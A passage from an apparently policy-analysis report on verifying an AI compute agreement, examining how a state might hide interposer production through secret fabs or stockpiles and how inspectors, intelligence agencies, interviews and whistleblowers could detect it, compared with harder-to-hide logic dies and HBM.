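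A secret fab is still the least likely of the three hiding places for a country that already has mature fabs. It would need its own cleanroom, machines and staff, any of which might attract attention, while an existing fab already has them for legitimate reasons. A country without mature fabs might have no other choice, but it would also have to get logic dies and memory from abroad.

### Stockpiles

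A government could avoid the need to hide production by making the interposers before an agreement took effect. There seems to be no public figure for how long finished interposers last in storage, but they contain only silicon, insulators and metal, and nothing in them obviously rules out storing them for years. The solder on the microbumps oxidises in air, so the owner would have to store the interposers in dry nitrogen or add the solder later.

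A stockpile of undeclared interposers would be cheap and compact. Interposers for 100,000 accelerators would take about 6,700 wafers, or 270 boxes. The wafers would weigh less than a tonne and cost $13 million at UMC's average price. Bridges for the same number of accelerators would fill 63 boxes and cost about $3 million. Either stockpile would fit in a storeroom, give off no radiation and use little power.

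Chinese companies have already stockpiled other components and equipment ahead of restrictions. Huawei stockpiled logic dies and HBM, and CXMT, expecting to be put on the Entity List, bought several years' worth of machines in 2024. Patel and colleagues note that officials and the press had given many months' notice of the American controls on HBM. Governments would probably negotiate an AI agreement in public for even longer, which would leave plenty of time to order interposers.

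A stockpile is less flexible than these figures suggest. An interposer's contacts and wiring must match particular logic dies and memory stacks, so interposers made in 2026 would probably not fit an accelerator designed in 2029. To use them, the owner would need matching logic dies and HBM, either from a stockpile or from continued supply of the old designs. Bridges have the same limitation. A stockpile would therefore be most useful for making more of an existing accelerator soon after an agreement began.

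The parties could reduce the risk by requiring foundries to declare past production as well as current stock. If a foundry had started 50,000 interposer wafers in the two years before the agreement and its customers could account for only 40,000, inspectors would know to look for the other 10,000. They would not know where those wafers were, and some might be unrecorded scrap.

### How much the technical obstacles matter

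Mask stitching would make it harder to start a hidden line quickly, because most fabs have never used it in production. But makers of large image sensors know how to do it, and other fabs could avoid it by using a wide-field scanner or making bridges.

Poor yield would matter even less. A commercial foundry could not sell interposers profitably if 70 percent were defective, but a government might accept that loss. With six good interposers per wafer instead of 20, a programme of 100,000 accelerators a year would need about 1,400 wafers a month. That is still less than 7 percent of an average mature fab's capacity, and would cost about $33 million a year at UMC's average price. Low yield would make the programme easier to detect mainly by requiring more wafers and creating more scrap.

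Mask orders could reveal undeclared production if an independent supplier made the masks. However, SMIC offers mask-making along with its other services, as 文 (2026) reports in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*. Few masks would be needed in any case, because an interposer needs only about ten layers and a single set of masks can print many wafers. Inspectors could examine SMIC's mask shop, but they would have no outside supplier's records to compare with SMIC's.

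These obstacles would delay a government that had never made interposers and might expose a careless one, but they would do little to stop a country with experienced foundries.

### Why logic and memory are harder to hide

The same 100,000 accelerators would also need logic dies, which far fewer fabs can make than interposers. If the accelerators resembled Nvidia's B200, their logic dies would take 380 to 640 wafers a month at the yields Epoch AI assumes, about as many as the interposers. While 244 fabs can make mature logic, Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities for the most advanced AI chips. The OECD finds 48 fabs that make logic below 20 nm, a wider category, and almost all of them make nothing else.

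The difference is especially large in China. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that the country makes fewer than 20,000 wafers at these nodes, presumably per month. The hidden programme would use at least 2 to 3 percent of those wafers, while its interposers would use 0.03 percent of China's mature capacity. SMIC's yields are lower than TSMC's, so the real share of logic wafers would be higher.

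Even this small part of the industry is hard to measure from outside. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, more than twice the Nikkei figure. The gap might be smaller than it looks, since the Nikkei figure is for output rather than capacity. China aims to reach 100,000 wafers within one or two years, which would make a few hundred hidden wafers much harder to notice.

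Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical equipment such as extreme-ultraviolet scanners could probably prevent covert chip production for years. Such tracking would not help with interposers, and it would miss some AI chips. Patel and colleagues note that an older ASML scanner, which China can still import, is good enough for 7 nm logic. Still, an advanced logic line needs many more specialised machines and engineers than an interposer line, and its wafers spend much longer in the fab.

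Memory might be the hardest part of the programme to hide. At eight HBM stacks per accelerator, the programme would need 800,000 stacks a year, or 40 percent of the 2 million that Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026. Diverting that many would leave China's declared accelerator production obviously short of memory, unless the government had a secret stockpile or chose an accelerator that doesn't use HBM.

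Smugglers have also disguised memory. Patel and colleagues describe a scheme in which two companies, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied non-functional chips to China with HBM attached. They believe the scheme stopped after they exposed it. A count of declared chips would have recorded these as ordinary products, so inspectors would have to check what is inside the packages as well as count them.

The programme would also need a packaging line to attach the dies and memory, and somewhere to run the accelerators. Each stage adds records, machines and people. A hidden programme is more likely to be discovered through one of these stages than through the interposer wafers.

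### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

Baker examined the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and found no case in which the agency's ordinary procedures led it to a secret site. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War.

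Intelligence agencies might find undeclared interposer production harder to detect than a secret reactor or enrichment plant. Those are separate facilities that satellites can photograph and spies can visit, while a few boxes of interposer wafers in a working fab look like any other boxes. An agency would more likely learn of the wafers from an employee, an intercepted message or stolen production records. It might then hesitate to share evidence that could expose its source, and a government accused on secret evidence could deny the charge.

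Whistleblowers could reveal the purpose of wafers that look ordinary from outside. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, including for claims about chip production, because both have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues say these methods are simple and need little new technology, but consider their effectiveness unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

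A programme is harder to hide when more people know about it. If each person has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, there is an 18 percent chance that someone reports it when 20 people know and an 87 percent chance when 200 do. The real chances would not be independent, because a government would choose people it trusted and punish anyone who talked. But a whole accelerator programme would still be harder to keep secret than its interposers. A small group at one fab might divert the wafers, while the whole programme would also need people to make logic dies and memory, assemble packages and operate data centres.

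Interviews would work best alongside the records. Inspectors could separately ask several process engineers which products a particular etching machine had processed that month, then compare their answers with the machine's log. An agreement would need to guarantee private interviews and offer protection abroad to whistleblowers and their families, since whistleblowers might be reporting their own government.

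There is little direct evidence of how often such violations are discovered. The nearest comparison is the smuggling of finished accelerators. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 of these. One American criminal case, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, concerns about 80,000 chips, almost as many as the hidden programme would make in a year.

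Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted computing power, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. This is an informed guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Inspectors with access to fabs might detect a larger share of undeclared interposers. But interposers could also be easier to hide, because they could stay within one country from the blank wafer to the finished package, while smuggled accelerators are bulky, expensive and have to cross a border.

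Epoch AI also points out that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. Similarly, one undeclared box from a fab could lead inspectors to years of altered logs. That prospect might deter a foundry's managers, who could not be sure that every colleague would stay silent. It would do less to deter a government that needed only a few months' production and did not mind being found out afterwards.
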